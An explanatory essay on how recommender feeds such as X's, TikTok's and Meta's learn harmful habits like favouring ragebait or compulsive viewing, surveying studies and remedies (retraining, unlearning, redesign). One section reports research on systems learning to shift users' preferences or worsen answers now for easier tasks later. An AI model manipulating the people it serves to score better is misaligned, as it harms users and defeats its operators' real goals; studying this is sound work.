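# Harmful habits learned by recommendation algorithms: retraining, unlearning and redesign

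## How a feed learns from its users, and which learned behaviour is harmful

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, using predictions learned from past behaviour. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X use these systems to fill their main screens. The systems learn from engagement signals, which are records of how long people watch, what they like and share, and whether they come back the next day. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, and the software works out from a huge number of past cases which items tend to draw which reactions from which people.

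The method is good at finding both things people enjoy and things they struggle to stop watching, and a log of viewing time looks much the same for either. So a feed can learn to select whatever keeps people in the app longer than they want, even if nobody at the company asked for that. To remove such a habit, engineers can retrain the system, remove the influence of particular data, give users buttons for correcting it, or change what the system optimises for. These remedies act on different parts of the system, and some cannot remove certain habits.

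### From a pool of candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in any detail, in 2023, and has released newer versions since. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version back from the user's screen to its sources. When someone opens the "For You" page, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models then score each post by predicting how the person will react to it. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

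The 2026 version keeps this outline but relies more on learned models. According to X's notes to the code (X, 2026), one neural network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The system then retrieves the posts from accounts the user doesn't follow whose numbers best match the user's. A separate transformer, adapted from the Grok language model, uses the user's history to estimate the probability of fifteen reactions to each candidate post, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to look, a tap on "not interested" and a report to the moderators.

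A single score then has to come out of all these probabilities. X gets it by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight X gives to that reaction. The posts with the highest S go to the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be inaccurate, from the weights, which are "a judgment made by the platform" about what each reaction is worth and cannot be tested against data. X has revised its weights at least once, changing the weight of a reply from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026.

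Social Media Today listed the main 2026 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of the same code, adds that each predicted second of viewing contributes 0.004. It also explains that the weights multiply the forecast of what one particular viewer will do, not a count of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as is popularly believed. The weight on a report is so large partly because reports are so rare.

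The calculation below uses X's weights and invented forecasts to show how the parts work together. Post A is a pleasant holiday picture, and post B is a political provocation.

| Reaction | Weight | Forecast for A | Adds to A | Forecast for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
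| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 30 seconds | 0.120 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.4% | −0.172 |
| Score | | | 0.104 | | 0.288 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like the picture, and half as likely to wave it away. The provocation still wins by almost three to one, nearly all of it on replies. The ordering is also fragile. If the chance of "not interested" for post B were 1 percent instead of 0.4 percent, its score would drop to 0.03 and the picture would lead. (X makes some adjustments after the sum, such as multiplying the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and marking down an author's second and third posts, but the sum does most of the sorting.)

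The app then shows the selected posts, logs what the user does with them, and uses the log in the next round of training. This cycle is called a feedback loop because the recommendations shape the behaviour that the system later learns from.

Short-video feeds follow the same steps with a different mix of signals. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026) describes gathering possible reels, narrowing them to between 10 and 100 with a lightweight model, making predictions about each, and ranking them by score. It lists ten of the significant predictions without giving their weights. Six concern whether the person will watch or keep watching, such as how long they will stay with a reel, whether they will finish it, and whether they will move on to another. Only two concern whether they will reject a reel, by hiding it or asking for less of its kind. The emphasis on watching matters because watching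 time, unlike a like or a reply, accumulates without any deliberate act by the viewer.

Nothing on Meta's list, or among X's fifteen reactions, is a forecast of whether the person will be glad to have spent the time. Explicit preferences, meaning what users say they want through surveys, settings or buttons, come in mostly as the negative terms. (Some platforms also survey users and rank by the predicted answers, which is a form of redesign.)

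Engagement also influences which version of the software a company keeps. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new source of candidates for one category of content. TikTok launched it in two steps and judged each with an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Over the two launches, engagement with the category rose by 4.15 percent and engagement across the app rose by 0.01 percent, which the engineers also counted as a gain. With tests this sensitive, a company can accumulate many tiny changes that each lengthen use slightly, even if no single change looks like a decision to keep people hooked.

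An outsider can check less of this than X's published code suggests. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release, and the parts that decide how posts rank were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published its weights and a small trained model. But a reader of the code still learns mainly how the system turns forecasts into a ranking, while the forecasts the full-sized model makes for different users depend on its training.

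### Learned habits, and what it would take to change one

A learned habit is a stable tendency to select a certain kind of content in certain circumstances, which a system picks up in training and nobody wrote by hand. Older recommenders contained many hand-written rules that engineers could delete. X now says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from its system. If its feed favours some kind of post, there may be no line of code that engineers can delete to stop it.

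According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X about their personal values, using a standard psychological scale of 19 values ranging from humility to hedonism. They then used the same scale to score the posts in each user's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which shows accounts the user chose. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with content they disagree with, and the system treats engagement as interest.

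X's feed can favour posts that annoy people without anyone having written a rule to that effect. The tendency follows from accurate forecasts and a high weight on replies, as in the table. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed this. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes a post in which he named the reply predictor as the largest contributor to ragebait and said that X had since given it "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, so the boost is fourfold. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer doubted this, based on their own feed.

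What X did there was neither retraining nor unlearning, and the difference decides which habits a company can hope to remove.

Retraining means fitting the model again on new or different data while the objective and the product stay the same. The objective is the quantity that training or ranking is set to maximise; in X's case it includes the weighted sum. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Redesign means changing the objective, the signals the system may use, or the interface. Retraining and unlearning can alter only the formula's forecasts (the p's). Redesign can alter the weights, add or drop predictions, or change only the interface, for example by switching off autoplay. Refitting the model without last month's viewing logs is retraining, while barring the system from using viewing time at all is redesign,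 as was X's boost for friends.

Suppose the forecasts are right, and this user has a 6 percent chance of replying to post B. Retraining on more and better data would make that forecast more reliable, and post B would still rank first. There is also no bad data to unlearn, since the user's past angry replies were real. Only a change to the objective, the permitted signals or the product would help.

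The forecasts may instead be wrong, perhaps because a younger brother borrowed the phone for a week, or because the user watched a run of grim videos during an illness and has since recovered. The system has then learned something false about the user's current behaviour, and fresh data or the removal of the misleading data could correct this without changing the objective. The remedy therefore depends on whether a habit rests on mistaken forecasts or on accurate forecasts of reactions that the company has chosen to reward. Real habits can involve both, because a feed that starts from a mistake then collects reactions to what it showed.

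### Heavy use, compulsive use and addiction

The Stanford result describes an unattractive habit, but it does not show that the habit keeps anyone in the app against their wishes. A feed full of disagreeable posts might drive people away. Asking whether a company has removed a harmful habit first requires saying what the harm is, and the public debate conflates at least three things.

Heavy use means only that a person spends many minutes per day on the phone, according to its log or a survey. It doesn't mean that the person minds. Someone who spends three hours a day on video calls and messages with family abroad is a heavy user and may be content.

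Compulsive use is use beyond what a person would choose on reflection. It is measured as the minutes they spend minus the minutes they would choose if they could decide in advance and stick to that decision. This difference is harder to observe than total time spent, but experiments can estimate it.

Clinical addiction is narrower, and researchers usually screen for it with a questionnaire. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* used a version of the Bergen scale, which has one question for each of six symptoms of addiction over the past twelve months. Respondents answer from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very common), so totals run from 6 to 30, and the study used 24 as the cut-off for addictive behaviour. The score is a screening result, not a diagnosis. The study also treats higher scores as a sign of both a more positive attitude towards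 Instagram and a higher risk of addiction, although these are different things. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* places "problematic use" between ordinary use and addiction. At this point, frequent use has become a habit and people begin to rely on the app to manage stress or bad moods.

Because so many meanings are in use, the parties to the dispute argue about different things. The European Commission said in February 2026 that TikTok's "addictive design" breaches EU law. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and pointed to its screen-time controls. In California, a jury found for a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM, who said that addiction to Google's and Meta's platforms had worsened her mental health. Meta has asked for the ruling to be overturned. Desmarais asked researchers about the question in *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?*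 Christian Montag of the University of Macau described a loop in which a like feels good, people post again to get another, and a habit forms; short videos speed this up because something new arrives every fifteen seconds or so. Natasha Schull of New York University compared the platforms to slot machines, but thought the companies probably did not set out to create addictions. She said that if asked, they would answer that they design to optimise engagement.

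Schull's answer seems right, though incomplete, and it shows why "addiction" is a poor basis for this subject. Juries care whether a company meant to addict people, and clinicians care whether a user scores 24 on the Bergen scale, but neither question settles whether a recommender has learned to take up time that people would rather have spent elsewhere. That can happen to someone who is nowhere near a clinical threshold.

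### The evidence on unwanted use

The best attempt to measure compulsive use comes from economics. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise an experiment they ran in 2020 with 1,933 American adults aged 18 to 64. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They use "addiction" to mean compulsive use that combines habit formation and self-control problems, not the clinical condition. They tested habit formation and self-control problems with separate interventions.

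To test whether social media use is habit-forming, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell, and it stayed lower after the payments stopped. If social media were not habit-forming, their use should have returned to its old level immediately.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which they usually could not lift immediately. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent of those who received it set limits, and the group's use stayed below that of the control group for the rest of the experiment. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool. A person whose use already matched their wishes would have no reason to set such limits or pay for them. The reductions also had some benefits, as people reported less lost sleep,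 less mindless use and fewer occasions of staying on longer than they intended, and their well-being rose modestly.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to both sets of results. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over an hour for 32 percent.

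These numbers are large, and the study design is strong because it uses data on what people did with their phones, not only what they said about them. But the 48 minutes was estimated with a model rather than measured directly, and a different model of self-control would give a different figure. The data also come from 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people at home, and the apps studied did not include TikTok, so the result may understate or overstate the effect of today's short-video feeds.

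A second body of research looks at mental health, and its most careful large study found no effect. In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) followed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester through three autumns, from 2021 to 2023. The pupils' average age at the start was 12 years and 7 months. Each year they reported how many hours they spent on social media on a normal school day, from none to seven or more, and answered ten questions about emotional difficulties associated with anxiety and depression.

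Pupils who used social media more had more symptoms. The correlation between pupils' stable levels of use and their stable levels of symptoms was 0.27 among girls and 0.12 among boys. But an unhappy child may turn to a phone, or something else in the child's life may cause both. So the researchers used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between pupils from changes within each pupil. They used it to test whether pupils who report more social media use than is usual for them one autumn also have more symptoms than is usual for them the next. For girls, each additional hour was associated with a change of −0.001 points on the symptom scale a year later, with a 95 percent interval from −0.009 to 0.006. The scale's standard deviation among girls was about 0.42, so even the top of that interval is a trivial effect. The results for boys were essentially the same. Analysing active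 use, such as chatting and posting, separately from passive scrolling revealed no harmful effect either. The one exception to these null results was that more passive use among boys in the first year predicted fewer symptoms in the second.

Birkbeck's *Heavy social media use in early adolescence associated with later depression and anxiety* reports on another cohort, of more than 2,300 young people in London. Those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at age 11 or 12 had more symptoms of depression and anxiety at 13 to 15. This conflicts less with the Manchester findings than it appears to, because the London study compared heavy users with other children, and the Manchester pupils also showed a link on that comparison. The link across the years disappeared only when each pupil was compared with themselves over time. The Manchester design is the better guide to cause.

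The survey has limits, which Cheng and colleagues set out. Pupils guessed their own hours, and the survey did not distinguish between platforms. The surveys were also a year apart, so the harm from a bad evening online could have faded well before the next one. The null result does not conflict with the 48 minutes, because the two studies measure different things. A teenager who spends an hour a day on an app and wishes they hadn't has lost that time, even if they are no more anxious a year later.

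### An algorithm is not an app

Neither study changed a recommender, which is a more basic limitation for anyone hoping to correct one. Allcott and colleagues changed the participants' incentives and gave them a tool, but left the feeds as they were. Their 48 minutes therefore includes the effects of everything that makes an app hard to leave: the ranking, the notifications, the endless scroll, the friends who use it, and the lack of anything better to do. Replacing the recommender with a chronological list would presumably remove some of those minutes but not all, and we can't tell from the experiment how many. The researchers acknowledge a related difficulty, writing that regulators will need more research and access to the platforms' data to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones.

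The Manchester survey is even less able to isolate the effects of recommendation algorithms. Its one question about hours combines private chats on Snapchat with videos chosen by TikTok's software, and its passive category combines algorithmic feeds with looking through friends' photographs. The survey could therefore find no overall effect of total hours even if a feed harmed some pupils, because messages from friends could help others. If it had found that more hours were harmful, that still would not have shown that a recommender was to blame.

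To isolate the effect of a recommendation algorithm, an experimenter has to change only the algorithm and keep the rest of the app the same. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field experiment of this kind at Netflix. Better recommendations raised engagement, and the effect held steady or grew during the experiment. The study also cites an estimate that returning to the leading recommendation method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people play something by 4 percent. This gives some idea of how much an algorithm alone can increase use, at least for a film catalogue, where people choose something and then watch it for an hour or two. A feed that picks a new item every fifteen seconds has many more chances to affect how long someone stays.

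But Netflix counted plays, and its customers may have wanted to watch more. A better test would combine the Netflix design with the economists' outcome. It would randomly assign users of the same app to a recommender with the suspect habit or one without it, then measure how much of their time on the app people in each group would give up if they could bind themselves in advance. If the habit increases this unwanted time, it is harmful. More viewing without more unwanted time would show only that the feed is popular.

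The comparison also has to include separate results for the people who lose the most time, because losses vary widely. In the 2020 experiment, about a fifth of participants lost almost no time to self-control problems and about a third lost more than an hour a day. An average of ten extra unwanted minutes could mean ten minutes for everyone, or a hundred minutes for one person in ten and none for the rest.

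## Where a learned habit is held

Training on engagement can produce compulsive use even when a company wants only to make its users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model of a platform that has no profit motive and tries to benefit its users. The platform can observe only how long users stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign that they are happier. This works well for some kinds of content but makes users worse off for others.

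Removing a learned habit requires knowing where it is held. It can be held in six layers: the objective, the logged data, the model's weights, each user's stored profile, the users themselves, and the interface. If a remedy changes only some of these layers, the habit can remain in the others. For example, if engineers replace the weights, people still follow the accounts they found through the old model.

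### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Posts or videos arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants, so any viewing beyond what that self would choose counts as compulsive use.

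Three numbers describe the content:

- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- q, or "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants another.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.

A fourth number, W, is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time.

A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. By then the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives the expected session length T and the expected benefit to the user S:

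T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if S would be negative.

The table below applies these formulas to four invented feeds. In each, v is 1.5 and W is 1, so a wanted item leaves the user half a point better off and an unwanted one leaves them a point worse off.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
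|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.85 | 10 if opened | 5.7 if opened | 0 (user stays away) | 0 (−0.7 if opened) |

The feed with longer-lasting interest and the moreish feed both raise session length from 10 items to 14, so an A/B test on session length would score them equally. But the first raises the user's benefit from 5 to 7, while the moreish feed cuts it to 1. Training on session length also rewards both equally, so the system will drift towards whichever kind of content is easier to find. In the last row, sessions lengthen steadily as the content becomes more moreish, and then a user who looked very keen gives up the app, which can surprise the platform.

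Moreish content is not always bad for people, since they may also enjoy it more. Suppose that q stays at 0.9 but an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, and falls after that. A platform maximising session length would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions average between 18 and 19 items and the user's benefit has fallen to zero.

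Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short one would do. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

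In this model, however, last week's viewing has no effect on today's, so it cannot represent the habit formation that Allcott and colleagues found. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used an older economic theory in which past consumption builds up a stock that makes the next unit more attractive. They treated the viewing time accumulated in a session as the stock and fitted the theory to logs from two groups of short-video users, of 10,000 and 1,411 people. Earlier viewing raised the measured appeal of the next clip for an average of 6.7 minutes in one group and 4.9 in the other, before fatigue set in. Shopping data from Taobao showed almost no such effect.

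This is evidence of momentum within a session, but it is weak evidence of regret. Xu and colleagues measured appeal by combining the predicted chance of a click with the share of the clip that the person watched, and someone enjoying themselves would produce much the same pattern.

### How the feedback loop entrenches a habit

Once a feed has begun to favour a kind of content, the data it collects can make the preference harder to dislodge. The loop runs as follows:

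1. The user watches some of the top-ranked items and swipes past others, partly on impulse.
2. The app logs these reactions, but learns nothing about how the user would have reacted to the items it left out.
3. At the next update, the system adjusts the user's profile and the shared weights to fit the log.
4. The new forecasts change what the user sees, and the cycle begins again.

Step 2 causes most of the trouble. Someone who watched grim videos for a fortnight may have become interested in gardening again, but the next log consists largely of reactions to more grim videos, so it contains little evidence of that interest.

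*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle and argues that biases accumulate with each round. The outcome is less predictable than that suggests, and there is a formal theory of when repeated retraining settles down. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) calls the evidence on the wider effects "sparse and often contradictory". In its simulated online shop, the loop broadened what each customer bought but concentrated total sales on fewer products.

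The best evidence from a working app comes from a campaign that was supposed to reduce use. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for the platform telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed the bonus for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

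In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break reminder is an item with low moreishness and low value, so adding some to a very moreish feed should shorten sessions. In this campaign, late-night use instead rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the bonus group than in the comparison group, although the bonus had affected at most one in 400 of a day's recommendations.

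Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the reminders were also celebrity videos. The recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, so it had rarely shown them celebrity videos and had gathered little evidence to correct its mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence. In the following weeks, the system recommended more games, anime and sport to the treated users, and categories more closely associated with celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain more. Live-stream viewing, which the ranking change did not cover, did not change.

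This is good evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter what a deployed recommender does for weeks afterwards. It is less clear where the change was stored, because the researchers could see what the system recommended but not its weights or profiles. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the system offered in almost every category. Either better matching or a new habit of staying up late could explain that. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an improved match between users and content, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether people were better off. Longer sessions alone are not enough to tell, as the table of invented feeds shows.

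### The incentive to change the user

The recommender in the sleep campaign apparently became better at predicting its users, but a system can also score better if its users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, caused by its own outputs. For example, people may come to like what a feed keeps showing them, or people with other tastes may leave, making the remaining audience more uniform.

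Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a training method reveals it to the system. Suppose a recommender would gain next month by narrowing a person's interests today. If its training rewards only the next click, the incentive exists but stays hidden, because the training doesn't connect today's choice with next month's gain. Training that takes later results into account can reveal the incentive, and the system may then learn to act on it.

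The researchers tested this with a deliberately simple task. A program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the right answer was always zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became trivial to predict. With ordinary training, the program learned to answer zero. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced programs that gave a worse answer now to get an easier task later, even though the measure of success hadn't changed.

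Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Its simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topic was at the top, and came back more often if they liked that topic. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed more quickly. The effect appeared only in recommenders already over 60 percent accurate. The researchers tried rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program would benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

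A/B tests work something like this outer loop when they run for weeks and companies keep the version with the best retention. A version that happened to make people more dependent on the app would do well in such a test, even if its own training objective covered only the next click.

Some companies now also train their algorithms for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest did this. Its engineers studied people who had used the app on no more than one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that predicted which of them would use it on at least three days a week for the next two. About 4 percent did. Saving images and exploring a chain of related ones, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", predicted this increase, while skimming many topics made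 it less likely to follow, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Pinterest then rewarded its ranking models for recommendations that led to the promising behaviour later in the session. Engagement and retention rose in A/B tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

Much of this may be good for users, since it favours things they save over things they skim. But it makes return visits a goal of training, and a system with that goal scores better for anything that brings people back, including a habit they would rather not have. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that any system trained over a long horizon has a direct incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. (Its remedy, a penalty on such shifts, is a form of redesign.)

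So the incentive exists in deployed systems, but the evidence that a recommender can learn to exploit it comes from simulations. Pinterest's results show that people came back more, which would also happen if the recommendations had improved. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has taught them to behave in ways its objective rewards. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that most large recommenders are proprietary, and that showing a harmful change in users is itself difficult.

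However, a feed can change people without having learned to do so. For anyone trying to remove a habit, whether users have changed matters more than whether the system had an incentive to change them.

### Finding the habit inside the system

The general way to locate a habit is to change one layer, hold the others fixed, and see whether the pattern goes away. Engineers can do this for the four layers inside the system while showing users little or nothing new. Outside auditors have rougher methods.

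A habit is in the objective if the forecasts are accurate and the ranking still favours content that people regret. Engineers can test for this by re-ranking a day's candidates, using the stored forecasts but different weights in the formula. If the pattern disappears, the habit was in the objective. In the earlier example of the holiday picture and the political provocation, lowering the weight of a reply from 5 to 1 puts the picture first, at 0.064 against 0.048, without retraining. Auditors rarely have the forecasts, but they can ask people after a session how worthwhile it was. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if ratings rise with session length and then start to fall, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop consuming. In that case, an objective that rewards every extra minute also rewards the minutes that make people worse off.

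Logged data can hold a habit because a log covers only the items the system showed. Forecasts may fit the log closely and still be badly wrong about other items. Engineers can test for this by adding a few randomly chosen items to people's feeds and comparing the reactions with the forecasts. If the forecasts hold for recommended items but fail for random ones, the log is misleading. The Indian short-video app studied in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) already includes random items to learn about its users' tastes. A log can also attribute one person's viewing to another, as when a younger brother borrows the phone. In that case, the pattern should weaken once engineers refit the model without those sessions.

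All users share the model's weights, so a habit held there also affects people whose own activity did not encourage it. Engineers can check by running an older or separately trained set of weights on the same profiles and candidates, with the same ranking formula. If the pattern disappears, it was held in the weights. An auditor can open several new accounts and record what is recommended to them before they have any history. A pattern that appears in all of them cannot come from individual profiles, although it could still come from the objective.

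A stored profile is the system's record of one person, such as the list of numbers X uses to summarise a user's history. A habit held in a profile follows the person. Engineers can test for this by ranking the same candidates with that user's profile left blank, or replaced with someone else's, and checking whether the pattern disappears. Users can run a cruder test by opening a second account. If the new feed lacks the pattern at first but develops it within days, the old profile was probably holding the habit, but the user's own behaviour is likely to be recreating it.

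### Habits held by the users themselves

No change to the recommender will erase the routines and tastes people take from a feed, or the list of accounts they follow. Users hold a habit themselves if it continues after they switch to a feed that doesn't try to predict what they will like, such as a chronological one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran this test on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

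Switching on the algorithmic feed raised people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with staying on the chronological feed, and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect, 11.7 percent of the people who switched followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8 percent of those who did not.

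Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, as neither political attitudes nor the kinds of accounts people followed changed significantly. Engagement fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues think the followed accounts explain much of the difference. If the algorithm has led someone to follow an activist, the activist's posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. Data from a small group who installed a browser extension support this. People who had spent the experiment on the algorithmic feed would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed than those who had stayed on the chronological one. The algorithm's influence persisted in the list of accounts people followed, which retraining X's ranking model would not change.

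Switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects, at least over seven weeks, but the evidence for this is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched it on and then off again. The people who switched it off were long-standing users of the algorithmic feed, while those who switched it on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and the two groups may respond differently. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and similar characteristics do not explain the asymmetry, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The clearest lasting effects also concern politics, and the small, uncertain fall in engagement does not show whether unwanted viewing persists in the same way.

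Kalra's much larger experiment looked at people's tastes separately from the time they spent on the app. For a month, 2 million users of the Indian app received randomly chosen posts, while 6 million kept the usual ranking. Time on the app fell by 35 percent among those who received random posts, so a good deal of their use depended on the algorithm. Their interest in hateful posts about minorities was more durable. They saw 27 percent fewer such posts but became 18 percent more likely to share the ones they saw, and a survey found no change in political attitudes.

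Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that the algorithm mostly caters to them. One result supports this quite well. People who had previously seen little hateful content saw more of it in the random feed but did not share more. But they saw only about three extra hateful posts in a month, which is a weak test of whether a feed can form a taste. Everyone in the experiment had also used the algorithm beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether a strong interest in hateful posts came from the person or from earlier months on the app.

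The fall in use is also less encouraging than it looks, because a random feed is a worse product and people may leave it whether or not they used the old one compulsively. The users whose activity fell most reported spending more time on other apps. If a person moves an hour of unwanted scrolling to another app, the change will look like a success in the first app's logs even though the person still has the habit.

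### The interface

The interface includes everything about the app that stays the same when the ranking changes, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications, and the position of buttons. On the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a video starts as soon as the app opens and repeats until the user swipes, so people can keep watching almost without deciding to. If people stop sooner when a feature such as autoplay is switched off, but the items and their order stay the same, the habit is held partly in the interface.

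*WatchLens* (2026), a platform for experiments on video recommendation, was built to separate these causes. In a trial with 1,000 popular short videos, the researchers kept the interface, the set of videos and the main feed the same, and changed only the rule for recommending further videos on the page where one plays. A rule that favoured similar videos lengthened sessions on all four measures, and total viewing time changed most. Since the interface did not change, the extra viewing must have come from which videos were recommended.

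*Can't Stop* (2026) examines users' habits instead of the algorithm's. For seven days, 104 people used short-video apps with three kinds of gradually increasing disruption to endless scrolling. The study recorded how soon they stopped after each disruption began, to learn how the effect varies with the situation and the person. A week was too short to show whether anyone's habits had changed for good.

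The results of such tests depend on what the feed contains at the time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, autoplay does little harm with content that people are glad to have watched, and much more with content that appeals mainly to the impulsive self. An engineer who tests autoplay on documentaries may learn very little about its effects in a feed of fifteen-second clips.

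## Retraining the model or restoring an earlier version

Retraining is usually the first remedy a company can try, because its engineers already retrain the recommender regularly to keep up with new videos, users and trends. If they suspect it has learned a harmful habit, they can change what goes into the next retraining or restore a version from before the habit appeared.

Both remedies replace the model's weights and leave the interface and the users as they were, so a habit held elsewhere can return.

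### Four ways to replace the weights

Retraining on more recent data works best when the model learned the habit from a period that has since ended. A model trained mostly on logs from the 2020 lockdowns, for example, would have learned how people watch when they are stuck at home, and newer logs would correct this. This is also the easiest option, since only the dates of the training data need to change. However, recent logs cover only the items that the current model recommended.

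Filtering is more precise. Engineers keep the same period but remove records they think are misleading, such as views that continued after the viewer fell asleep. Someone has to decide in advance which records those are. Filtering also can't add data that was never logged, such as reactions to videos the old model didn't recommend.

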